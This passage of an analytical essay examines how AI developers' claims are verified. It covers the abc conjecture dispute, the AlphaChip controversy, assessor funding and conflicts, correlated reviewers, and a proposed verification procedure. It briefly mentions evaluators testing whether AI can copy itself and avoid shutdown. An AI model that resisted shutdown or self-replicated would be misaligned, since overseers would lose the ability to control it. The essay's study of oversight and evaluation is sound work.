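The second statement followed on September 11, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed it, and Tao (2026) published it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object that companies use these problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians value famous problems because solving one used to be a sure sign of new understanding. They write that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up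 or for citing earlier work. They also point out that AI's ideas need "willing mathematicians" to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject, but they don't say who should pay these mathematicians.

More than 7,000 people had signed by September 18, when Proofs and Prompts published *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one response, Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have changed before. Already, no single mathematician can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups. Nguyen writes that it may similarly take a village of mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces, and that this isn't necessarily a bad thing.

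Developers also argue more broadly, as Altman did in October, that public results benefit everyone. This is a strong argument for publishing. Publishing the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for instance, let everyone whose work relied on the hypothesis know that it was false. But the argument doesn't justify the rush, because readers would have lost little if OpenAI had spent another month on the write-up and citations of its August results. A company racing a competitor, however, can lose the credit in a day. Competition also affects who gets credit. By Tristan Buckmaster's account, OpenAI offered to let him write the paper about its Navier–Stokes result but ruled out his collaborator Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

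The mathematicians have their own interests at stake, because solving famous problems has brought them jobs, prizes and influence, and AI could make that skill much less scarce. Their warning that a flood of results "could destroy fertile ground" is a prediction, with little evidence so far for or against it. Their complaint about attribution is much better supported, since experts had already found inadequate credit in OpenAI's August papers.

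### How AI assessors are funded now

Developers pay for some outside checking, in cash or in kind. OpenAI commissioned the FrontierMath benchmark and covers the computing for Transluce's assessment. The British government funds AISI, and METR has relied mainly on donations. Anthropic is one of the investors in Goodfire, a commercial company now examining models for OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Many of the mathematicians who check AI proofs are not paid for it.

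Each source of funding brings its own bias. An assessor paid by a developer has a reason to be lenient. One that depends on donors worried about AI may have a reason to sound alarming, since a reassuring report could make its work seem less urgent. A government body may avoid offending companies that its ministers want to attract.

For most of them, though, access probably matters more than money. Even if METR took no money from Anthropic, it would still need Anthropic's permission to get access. In Gujarat, by contrast, the factories lost control over both the auditor's payment and the choice of auditor.

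### Comparing the remedies

A pooled fund would collect money from all developers, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computing, and pay assessors the same fee whatever they found. This would be affordable. If an experienced assessor costs $300,000 a year, the two person-years that Apollo Research may spend at OpenAI would cost about $600,000, or 6% of the estimated computing bill for the Navier–Stokes proof. But if each developer could still choose its assessor, the lenient ones would get the most work. Duflo and colleagues expected central payment to fail for the same reason if factories could still choose who assessed them.

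Assigning assessors would solve that problem if they also had a right of access. Because so few organisations are qualified, a public body would probably have to match them to companies by skill and rotate them every few years. It would also have to exclude assessors with a stake in the developer or a rival. Of the remedies, assignment does most to raise p, because an assessor that doesn't fear losing the client is more likely to report what it finds, but developers also have the most reason to resist it.

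Bounties for errors would pay academics who now check papers for free, but they work poorly when errors are rare. If checking a paper takes 50 hours and a specialist's time is worth $100 an hour, each check costs $5,000. OpenAI had retracted three of the roughly 400 October papers that had no Lean code, or about 0.75%. At that rate, a bounty would have to be around $670,000 per error to cover the cost of checking. The true error rate is probably higher, and at 10% a bounty of $50,000 would be enough. Because bounties pay only for errors, organisers would also have to sort real errors from speculative reports, many of them written by AI. A flat fee for a signed report makes more sense for long proofs, and it also pays reviewers who find nothing wrong. Bounties suit benchmark questions better, since a wrong answer key is quick to confirm.

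A duty to publish corrections would be the cheapest of the four and could start immediately. OpenAI reworded its claim about the ten August results without a correction note, so people who read the first version had no way of knowing it had changed. A developer could date every change, keep the old wording visible and send the correction to the journalists who received the original announcement. That would raise L, because more people who believed the claim would learn it was wrong.

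This duty also gives a company less reason to look for its mistakes, because it would have to publicise any it found. Regulators or customers could reduce the problem by being far more lenient about errors that a developer finds and reports than about errors it hides. In the model's terms, L might be 5 for a mistake the developer reports promptly and 100 for one that outsiders expose after the developer knew about it. A developer that has found an error worth 10 would then lose 5 by reporting it. If it stayed quiet and faced a 20% chance of exposure, it would have an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 100, an average loss of 12.

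## When experts do not converge

Better access and pay would get more claims checked, but the checkers might still disagree. In two disputes, capable experts have studied a claim for years without agreeing on it. One dispute began in 2012 with a mathematical proof by a single author, and the other with an AI system that Google described in *Nature* in 2021.

### A proof that few people could read

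On August 30, 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers on his website. He said they proved the abc conjecture. Scientific American's *Math Mystery* describes the papers as more than 500 pages of dense symbols, the result of over a decade of solitary work.

The conjecture is about positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor other than 1, and their sum c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is much larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so d is 330. But for 1 + 8 = 9, the only primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6, which is smaller than c. The conjecture is that clear exceptions like this are rare, meaning that for any exponent greater than 1, c is larger than d raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

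To judge the proof, experts had to learn a new theory, which Mochizuki calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). It has its own vocabulary and depends on a large body of earlier work. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) lists 17 earlier papers that a complete formal proof would have to cover. Experts can often see that a proof is important before they know whether it is right. According to Inference (2019), number theorists could confidently call Andrew Wiles's first, flawed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem groundbreaking, but they could not say the same of Mochizuki's proof.

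People also disagreed about whose job it was to overcome this difficulty. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that anyone who claims a proof is responsible for convincing other mathematicians, who have no duty to try to understand it. Mochizuki describes a vicious cycle in which mathematicians won't study the papers seriously until they are confident the theory is correct, and can't become confident without studying the papers. He adds that when he calls the disputed logic simple, people reply that such a deep result couldn't possibly follow from it. The cycle is real, but an author can do more than anyone else to break it, as Louis de Branges did in 1984 by going through his manuscript with specialists in Leningrad.

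### From Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12

Mochizuki approaches the abc conjecture through elliptic curves. Each curve has a height h, which roughly measures how complicated the curve is, and the conjecture follows from a good enough upper limit on these heights. Mochizuki wants to show that multiplying h by a large number N barely changes it, so that Nh ≤ h + C for some modest C. Rearranging gives h ≤ C/(N − 1), which is the kind of limit he needs.

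The factor N comes from raising numbers to the Nth power. This preserves multiplication, because (xy)ᴺ = xᴺyᴺ, but not addition, because (x + y)ᴺ generally differs from xᴺ + yᴺ. Mochizuki therefore takes two copies of ordinary arithmetic and connects them only through structures that are preserved, such as multiplication. Theorem 3.11 of his third paper describes how to reconstruct part of one copy from what the two share, up to certain ambiguities. Corollary 3.12 is the inequality he draws from that theorem.

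In March 2018 two German number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that there was no proof and that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy".

They objected to how the argument compares sizes. They simplified the theory and traced how six of its measuring scales are supposed to match. Following the matches one way round multiplies a size by the average of 1², 2², …, m², where m depends on a prime number chosen at the start. Following them the other way leaves the size unchanged. If m is 5, the average is 11, so the same size would have to equal 11 times itself. Including the missing factor makes the scales agree, but the inequality then no longer limits h. In the simplified version above, Nh ≤ h + C becomes something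 like Nh ≤ Nh + C, which is true for every h.

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had merged objects that the theory has to keep apart. In his view, the inequality comes from calculating the size of one object in two ways inside a single copy, not from comparing sizes across the two copies. One calculation is direct, and the other uses the reconstruction, which gives a range of possible values. If the direct value lies within that range, Corollary 3.12 follows.

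### Published but not accepted

Mochizuki had submitted the papers to his own institute's journal, of which he was chief editor. A separate committee that excluded him handled the papers, and the journal accepted them in 2020 and published them in 2021. The editors decided to publish even though critics had sent them a record of detailed objections from an online discussion. Peter Woit, a Columbia mathematician who has followed the dispute on his blog, wrote in *Latest on abc* that it was unheard of for a major journal to publish an important proof that experts were publicly calling flawed. Scholze said that his judgement "has not changed in any way".

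Kirti Joshi, at the University of Arizona, takes a third position. Joshi (2024) calls Mochizuki's papers "quite opaque and labyrinthine" and says that his own work completes their proof. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), he argues that the proof needs many different versions of a certain arithmetic structure and that Mochizuki never clearly showed that these versions exist. He says Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that the versions can't exist.

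Joshi's work has not brought the two sides together. He writes in *Report on Scholze–Stix–Mochizuki Controversy* that Mochizuki rejected it in colourful language, that both sides have been reluctant to acknowledge it publicly, and that many specialists have stayed out of the discussion. He calls the professional consequences "substantial and academically debilitating". This is his own account, but it shows why few people would volunteer to mediate.

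### The dispute in Lean

The most serious attempt at mediation, Project LANA, began in private in 2023. Based at ZEN University in Japan, it set out to use the proof assistant Lean to check the disputed step. The team includes Hoshi, who defends the proof; Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who had led the formalisation of a difficult theorem of Scholze's; and the American number theorist Kiran Kedlaya. Kedlaya says in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that he had come to believe a miscommunication caused the inconsistency Scholze and Stix reported, and so considered the matter unresolved.

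Project LANA (2026) agrees with Mochizuki that the mismatched scales don't by themselves refute his strategy, because he doesn't intend to compare sizes across the two copies. After five intensive meetings in 2025 and early 2026, the team had reduced years of argument to whether the two calculations agree for some allowed choice in the reconstruction. His strategy needs them to agree, but the team could not find a proof that they do. Its members believe that such a proof would establish Corollary 3.12, and with it the abc conjecture. They have not decided whether Mochizuki's proof has a gap or whether they don't yet understand it well enough.

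Mochizuki's group has started its own Lean project. In April he reported "skeletal" code for the final part of the disputed step. He said it recorded the logic in a form nobody could deny but was not ready for release. The LANA team welcomed the code but found that it contained many *black boxes*, parts whose contents nobody has yet formalised. If the disputed agreement is inside one of them, Lean can confirm only that the agreement implies the conclusion. The LANA team also chose not to publish its own Lean code with its July report, so outsiders couldn't examine either version.

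In *Various and Sundry*, Woit concludes that LANA found a precise gap at the point where Scholze and Stix said there was a problem. This is mostly right, although the team explains the problem differently. An argument is not yet a proof if willing experts can't complete one of its steps after years of work, even with help from the author's closest colleague. The step may still be true, and someone may eventually complete it.

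Another claimed proof of the abc conjecture came in early December 2026. According to Raw Story's *The world will never be the same* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and a colleague, working "heavily heavily" with Claude, had proved abc and many other famous conjectures. The result includes an explicit formula for the constant in the abc inequality, according to 鹭羽's *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界* (2026). Hunt's *Levent Alpöge* (2026) explains that the first release contained 41 Lean files that state theorems but have "sorry" in place of the proofs. Alpöge's correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good reason to take this announcement seriously, but those files gave other people no proof to check.

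A complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would still leave open whether Mochizuki's proof is valid, because a faulty argument can reach a true conclusion. Corollary 3.12 might still not follow from Theorem 3.11, but far fewer people would care about that dispute once the conjecture was settled.

### Whether the disagreement is deep

Philosophers call a disagreement *deep* when it resists rational resolution, often because the two sides don't share the assumptions needed to settle it. Aberdein (2022), in *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics*, argues that mathematics can have such disagreements and offers the abc dispute as a possible example. He links this to the question of whether mathematics can have revolutions. If IUT requires a new way of reasoning about mathematical objects, experts who judge it by the old way may misjudge it, and its supporters will think their objections miss the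 point.

Aberdein looks to the intellectual virtues of the people arguing, such as their willingness to listen, to resolve the dispute. Its history partly supports him. Scholze and Stix described their week in Kyoto as constructive and thanked their hosts, yet afterwards the two sides still couldn't agree on what the argument was. The LANA team made more progress because its members spent over a year learning the theory and included someone who believed in it.

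That progress also suggests that the two sides disagree less deeply than it appears. Both accept that Corollary 3.12 has to follow from earlier results by ordinary logic, and Mochizuki himself says Lean can record the argument precisely. If they can agree on a formal statement of the missing step, they don't need to agree on a philosophy of mathematics. Until 2026, nobody had written that statement in a form both sides would discuss.

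### Google's chip designer

The AlphaChip dispute began with a 2021 paper in *Nature* about *macro placement*, the step in chip design where engineers decide where to put a chip's large components, such as blocks of memory. Their placement affects how much wiring the chip needs and how fast it runs. A Google team led by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini reported that an AI system had learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many layouts and gets a higher reward for better ones. They said the system matched or beat human designers within hours.

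Outsiders couldn't repeat the main experiment because Google had tested the system on its own confidential chips. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method as well as it could, tested it on other designs and got worse results. Kahng had praised the work in a *Nature* commentary that he later retracted, according to Baxtel's *Google DeepMind refutes criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) drew on two evaluations to argue that Google's method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old algorithm that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the improvements. He also said that the *Nature* paper had withheld most of the inputs and some critical steps.

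Goldie and Mirhoseini's system had practised on 20 chip blocks before its test, while Kahng's group had skipped this *pre-training*. In a statement to The Register (2023), Goldie and Mirhoseini reasonably replied that a learning method "will of course perform worse if it is not allowed to learn". They and a co-author added in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Kahng's group had used half as many graphics processors and a twentieth as many experience-gathering programs, had stopped training too early, and had tested on unrepresentative designs. They also pointed out that one of the papers Markov relied on was his own.

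Both sides claim support from *Nature*, which investigated and in 2024 published an addendum. Goldie and Mirhoseini say the addendum upheld their work. Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)* emphasises that it also disclosed the study's use of position data from commercial design software, which the original paper had left out. If that software had already found good positions for many parts, it might account for some of the study's results.

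The dispute also became personal. Google fired a researcher who had criticised the work, and he sued. Markov's article raised suspicions of fraud, but Goldie and Mirhoseini say the whistleblower behind those suspicions told a Google investigator that he had no evidence. People on both sides have money at stake. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* notes that Markov worked for Synopsys, which competes in chip-design software. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence.

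Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says the method has produced "superhuman" layouts for three generations of Google's AI chips, and Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* puts the number at four. Google probably wouldn't keep using a useless tool, but the fact that it uses AlphaChip doesn't show how good the layouts would have been with the best alternative method.

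The missing evidence is a head-to-head comparison, which Wikipedia reports does not exist because the original data are proprietary. In 2024 Google released a pre-trained version of its system, AlphaChip, which partly answers the complaint about secrecy, but outsiders still don't have the original chips. Google could also run AlphaChip on public designs with as much computing as it thinks necessary. Madden, a critic, told Communications of the ACM that if the system works, Google could run these benchmarks itself and astonish everyone. Google could have ended the argument more easily than anyone else, though its failure to publish such a test proves nothing.

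### The experimenter's regress

Kahng's group got poor results either because the method is poor or because the group used it badly. The sociologist Harry Collins called this kind of problem the *experimenter's regress*. He had studied physicists who tried to replicate Joseph Weber's experiments after Weber claimed, around 1970, to have detected gravitational waves. You can't tell whether a detector works without knowing what it should find, and you need a working detector to learn that. When other groups found nothing, Weber could blame their detectors.

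Two people can reason correctly about a failed replication and reach very different conclusions. Suppose both initially think there is a 50% chance that a method works as claimed. A replication will certainly fail if the method doesn't work, and will fail with probability b if it does, because the replicator might make a mistake. After one failure, the chance that the method works is b/(1 + b). A sceptic who trusts the replicator and sets b at 10% now gives the method a 9% chance, while a defender who sets b at 80% gives it 44%.

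More failures lower the defender's estimate further only if they have different possible causes. If the groups' possible mistakes are independent, the estimate falls to 34% after three failures. But if all three groups skipped pre-training, that one mistake could explain every failure, and the estimate stays at 44%.

To escape the regress, the two sides have to agree that the replicators' setup is sound before they see the result. The replicators could first show that it reproduces a result nobody disputes, such as Google's published score on one of its own chip blocks. If Google won't share a block, its researchers could inspect the setup and approve it in advance. Either way, Google's researchers could no longer blame the setup for a bad result. The same excuse is available for almost any test of an AI model, because results depend heavily on elicitation.

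### Five ways a dispute can end

A community can reach closure, meaning it stops treating a question as open, without anyone having found the right answer. In a 1987 book on scientific controversies, the philosophers H. Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan distinguished several ways of reaching closure.

A *sound argument* ends a dispute on its merits, as when an anonymous commenter found the faulty step in Norbert Blum's proof that P ≠ NP. A dispute also ends when there is *consensus*, meaning that nearly everyone comes to agree, even if no single argument convinced them. Many number theorists had rejected Mochizuki's proof by 2018, but there was no consensus because his supporters never rejected it.

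A dispute can also end by *procedure*, when a body with authority gives a ruling. Both disputes went through such a procedure and continued. A ruling ends a dispute only if the losing side accepts the body's authority, and in each case critics had obvious reasons to doubt it. Mochizuki was chief editor of the journal that published his proof, and *Nature* was reviewing a paper it had chosen to publish.

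*Negotiation* ends a dispute through a compromise. A company can compromise by narrowing its claim, although nobody can negotiate over whether a theorem follows. Google could say only that AlphaChip, after pre-training, beat Google's engineers on Google's chips in 2021. That could be true even if the critics are right about commercial software and public designs.

Finally, people may *lose interest*. In *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, Woit writes that after Scholze and Stix's report the mathematical community "has lost interest and moved on". Kedlaya recalls the same effect and thinks people stopped working on IUT partly because they believed the report had found a basic inconsistency. Loss of interest is easy to mistake for consensus, but it can leave a problem for other people. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes mathematicians who are trying to bring anabelian geometry, the field on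 which IUT builds, out of the shadow of the dispute.

Disputes over claims about AI models probably end most often because people lose interest. A developer can replace a model within months, and few people will spend a year finding out whether the old one had the ability described on its launch page.

### Why counting experts misleads

One way to judge an unresolved dispute is to count the experts on each side. In Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018), a supporter of Mochizuki said that between 12 and 18 mathematicians had studied the proof in depth and believed it, while Brian Conrad of Stanford said that only people in "Mochizuki's orbit" had vouched for it.

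Conrad's objection matters because experts who learn from the same source tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n reviewers each estimate the same quantity, with error variance σ². If every pair of errors has correlation r, the average of their estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent reviewers' estimates would be equally precise, so this is called the *effective number* of reviewers.

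| Reviewers | Effective number if r = 0.1 | If r = 0.5 | If r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Ten reviewers whose judgments have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent reviewers, and 100 count as about 2. The effective number can't exceed 1/r, however many reviewers there are. At r = 0.5, it hardly matters whether 12 or 18 people had studied Mochizuki's proof, since 12 count as about 1.8 and 18 as about 1.9.

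The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no verdicts, where shared errors can be even more misleading. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 20% chance of wrongly approving a bad proof. If they err independently, all ten will approve it about once in 10 million cases. If half the time they all follow the same source, which is wrong 20% of the time, all ten will approve it in about 10% of cases.

This also applies to Mochizuki's critics. A hundred number theorists who reject the proof because they trust Scholze and Stix add little to what Scholze and Stix found. A reader who worked on the theory and then agreed with them counts for more. Reciprocity Project's *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* is by a mathematician who visited Mochizuki several times, attended conferences on the theory, and eventually accepted Scholze and Stix's basic criticisms. Even this verdict isn't fully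 independent, since the mathematician knew of their report.

A shared funder can also create correlated errors, especially if the funder cares about the answer. Nobuo Kawakami, a Japanese businessman, helps fund Project LANA and has also offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper that shows an essential defect in IUT. It isn't obvious which verdict he would prefer, so the shared funding is a fairly weak reason for suspicion. Correlated errors are a greater risk when assessors depend on one AI developer. OpenAI decides what its four embedded assessors may see, so if all four found nothing wrong, the same missing records could explain all four verdicts.

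Copies of the same AI model, like those that reviewed Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, may be the most strongly correlated reviewers. If r, the correlation between their errors, is 0.9, a hundred copies count as 1.1 independent reviewers. Different prompts might lower r somewhat, and adding a model from another company would probably lower it more, though companies train their models on much of the same text. An organiser could estimate r by giving reviewers arguments with planted errors and recording how often they miss the same ones.

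Counting stops mattering once a single reviewer identifies a false step that others can check.

### Signs that a dispute will not close by itself

Some disputes end with time, as the one over Perelman's proof did when outsiders steadily filled in the details. A dispute is unlikely to end this way unless the number of independent people who understand the claim is growing. More than five years after Mochizuki posted his papers, Conrad still knew of nobody outside Mochizuki's circle who would vouch for them, even off the record.

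It is also a bad sign when each side says the other has misunderstood the claim, and neither can restate the other's position in words the other accepts. Further papers and replies then give people more to read without changing anyone's mind. Mochizuki was still publishing lists of his critics' misunderstandings seven years after the Kyoto meeting (Mochizuki 2025, *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*).

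Experts are less likely to agree about a disputed experiment when the claimant criticises every failed replication but hasn't said in advance what a fair one would look like. Agreement is even less likely if the claimant also holds the only data that could settle the matter and loses nothing by keeping them private. Google can keep using AlphaChip whatever its critics think, so the missing comparison is unlikely to appear unless someone makes Google's next sale, publication or approval depend on it.

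## A procedure for verifying a developer's claim

A regulator, a large customer or a journal could refuse to act on a developer's claim until outsiders had checked it in an agreed way. The nine steps below are a proposal for such a check. Nobody has run all nine together, but people have tried most of them separately.

| Proposed step | A failure it guards against | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|
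| 1. Write the claim so that it could be false | Outsiders can't tell how many incidents would turn Anthropic's "low" risk rating into "moderate" | Familiar in psychology and medicine, rare in AI |
| 2. Freeze the model version and test conditions | Meta entered a special version of Maverick on Chatbot Arena | Some AI benchmarks do this |
| 3. Lodge the evidence with an outsider | Nobody has shown whether OpenAI's models learned from Tristan Buckmaster's drafts | First Proof posted encrypted answers before its test |
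| 4. Choose assessors whom the developer does not pick alone | Auditors hired by factories in Gujarat reported false readings | Tried on Gujarat's pollution audits |
| 5. Run machine checks first | A sign error led to three retractions among OpenAI's October papers | Routine for formal proofs |
| 6. Have two groups work separately | Anthropic and AISI discussed their findings on Mythos 5 as they worked | Tried in brain research |
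| 7. Keep a public register of objections and answers | An editor learned only at a party why no expert would comment on a paper | Tried on the Erdős problems website |
| 8. Issue a graded verdict | Both sides of the AlphaChip dispute claim support from *Nature* | Planned for a "science court" in 1976; the grades below are new |
| 9. Set a review date and a rule for withdrawal | Errors stayed in FrontierMath for about nineteen months | Brundage and colleagues recommend expiry dates for AI audits |

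### Before anyone sees a result

A falsifiable claim specifies the model, the tasks, the conditions, a rate and the result that would refute it. Developers usually leave out the last of these. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, developers should report what would falsify their conclusions and whether they registered this in advance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with that standard, and found that none gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions.

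A developer could also commit in advance to the wording of its announcement. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers misrepresent AI capabilities, specified beforehand what its abstract would say for each possible result. A similar rule would bar an executive from describing ten problems as "previously unsolved" in a post when a literature search had found old proofs of them.

Freezing the conditions means fixing the model version, the surrounding software, the budget and the number of attempts. In Reuel and colleagues' collection of benchmark results, 78% leave out at least one detail of the setup, most often the limit on output length. By contrast, Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours, on the benchmark of open Erdős problems. Epoch also tries larger budgets, but it lists those solutions separately and doesn't count them towards the score.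 A developer could publish its own best run separately in the same way.

The developer then gives its prompts, logs and failed runs to an outside body. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes, so that others can check that nobody has swapped the evidence.

Developers will object that some of this evidence is too secret to hand over. They could keep it on their own premises, publish only the files' fingerprints and let assessors read the files there. If details might help someone build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and print its statement in the report. Readers then have to trust that body, which is better than trusting the developer. But if a developer shows the decisive evidence to nobody, assessors can only say that the claim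 is unresolved.

Scientists have tested a version of these opening steps. In a *registered report*, as *Decisions, decisions* explains, researchers send a journal their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. If referees approve the plan, the journal agrees in principle to publish the study whatever the result. The researchers then do the study and submit a second manuscript, and the referees check that they followed the plan. More than 300 journals offered this format by late 2021, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*.

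The registered report format seems to greatly reduce the share of positive results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Less selective reporting probably explains much of the gap, though researchers may also choose the format more often for ideas they doubt.

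Filing a plan without the journal's promise may achieve much less. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 psychology studies that had public plans with 193 related studies that didn't, and those with plans did not report fewer positive results. Researchers also depart from their plans. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a study in which only 13% of clinical trials reported outcomes that fully matched what they had registered. So for AI claims, someone has to compare the final announcement with the registered plan, and an outside body has to publish the result even if the developer dislikes it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that conferences and journals encourage or require such plans, and that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried.

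### Choosing assessors and dividing the work

An independent body would keep a list of qualified assessors. The developer could remove anyone with a stated conflict of interest, such as a job at a competitor, and the body would choose from the rest.

Critics can fairly object that there are too few experts to carry out this procedure. METR's November report on Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If two groups each did that much work on 20 claims a year, they would need about 1,080 person-weeks, or roughly 23 people working full-time. The AI industry can easily pay 23 people, but few people have the skills, and many of those who do already work for developers. Until that changes, it makes sense to save the full procedure for claims on which a release, a large sale or a legal duty depends.

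Assessors can save time by running automated checks first. Software can compile a proof, rerun a scoring script, look for test questions in the training data and count missing runs. These checks can't show whether a result that passes them means what the developer says it does. Shortly before the first answers to First Proof came out in February, Tao warned that a Lean proof written by AI without an expert's supervision can be "unsatisfactory or even worthless". Someone therefore still has to ask Kevin Buzzard's four questions about a proof that compiles.

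The two groups would get the same lodged evidence but choose their own tests. Each would lodge its findings before seeing the other's, and they would meet only after both had done so. If they talked earlier, one group could easily adopt the other's mistake.

### Rivals who design the test together

Sceptics and defenders of a claim can also design a test of it together, which researchers call an *adversarial collaboration*. For *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues brought supporters of the two rival theories together with neutral researchers. They agreed in advance on what each theory predicted, what would count as a failure and how to interpret it. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images, using three methods, each in at least two laboratories.

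Both theories failed important predictions. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, and integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back. The researchers found neither. The missing burst was especially hard to blame on weak equipment, because they had recorded strong responses elsewhere or at other moments. The neutral researchers still declined to give a verdict, and each theory's supporters wrote their own interpretation. Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times that the project ran into the "same sharp-elbowed conflicts" it was meant to avoid.

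Ferrante and colleagues note that theorists can revise their account of where consciousness arises in the brain and keep the mathematical core of their theory. A developer could similarly defend its claim after a failed test by saying that better prompting would have worked. Freezing the prompts before the test rules out this defense.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that narrowed disagreement even less. It recruited 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records. For eight weeks they read, debated and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10%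 to 0.12%. Many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

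A claim about what a model does today should be much easier to settle than a forecast for 2100. But the result suggests that assessors should check early on whether the two sides can name a test that would change either side's mind. If they can't, assessors should record the disagreement rather than pay for testing.

### Objections and answers in public

The Erdős problems website shows how a public register can work. Thomas Bloom added a comment section to it in August 2025. That November, Wouter van Doorn posted progress on a problem about sets of integers. According to Quanta Magazine, Terence Tao claimed later that day to have found a flaw, van Doorn answered him, and Tao accepted the argument. Readers can see the objection and why it failed. After another user corrected Kevin Barreto's claim about Problem 333, Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

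After several months of this, the site published guidance on how to increase confidence in AI-generated proofs. Tao thinks much of it applies well beyond Erdős problems, and particularly recommends a properly supervised Lean proof. But even with this guidance, a bad paper may go unread, and Bloom complains of AI-generated papers of 100 to 200 pages that "no human has read". A register for developers' claims should therefore require a named person who has read the evidence and will answer questions about it. Critics would have to identify the step, test or record they dispute, which would also keep out most vague objections written by AI.

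The register should also mark claims that nobody has reviewed, because readers may otherwise take a lack of objections as approval. A small public list of AI attempts at Erdős problems, which mehmetmars7 keeps in *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, labels such attempts "unreviewed".

### A verdict in grades

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution that journalists later named the *science court*. As *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) describes the design, scientists on each side of a public dispute would present their facts and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientist-judges. The judges would not address policy. They would publish an opinion that separated uncontested statements, contested statements on which they had reached a finding, and questions they couldn't answer from the evidence.

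President Ford's administration took up the plan in 1976, and leaders of 28 scientific organisations endorsed testing it. Interest faded after Jimmy Carter became president. Minnesota's governor suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed to take part, and nobody has ever held a full science court.

Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls refereeing the opening stages of a small trial of a science court, on the health effects of power lines. The opposing scientists had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Mazur sent one side's list of claims to the other, which called them vague and untestable. The revised list was much better, and the exchange cleared up several disagreements. In this and other trials, the remaining questions couldn't be answered because the data didn't exist.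 Mazur concluded that a science court needs a referee to help list the agreed and disputed facts, but doesn't need judges.

That conclusion suits disputes about chemicals and radiation better than many disputes about AI, where assessors can often run the missing test. Mazur also found that the side losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side needed prodding. A developer whose claim is unchallenged has the same reason to decline, so the procedure will work only if something the developer wants depends on taking part.

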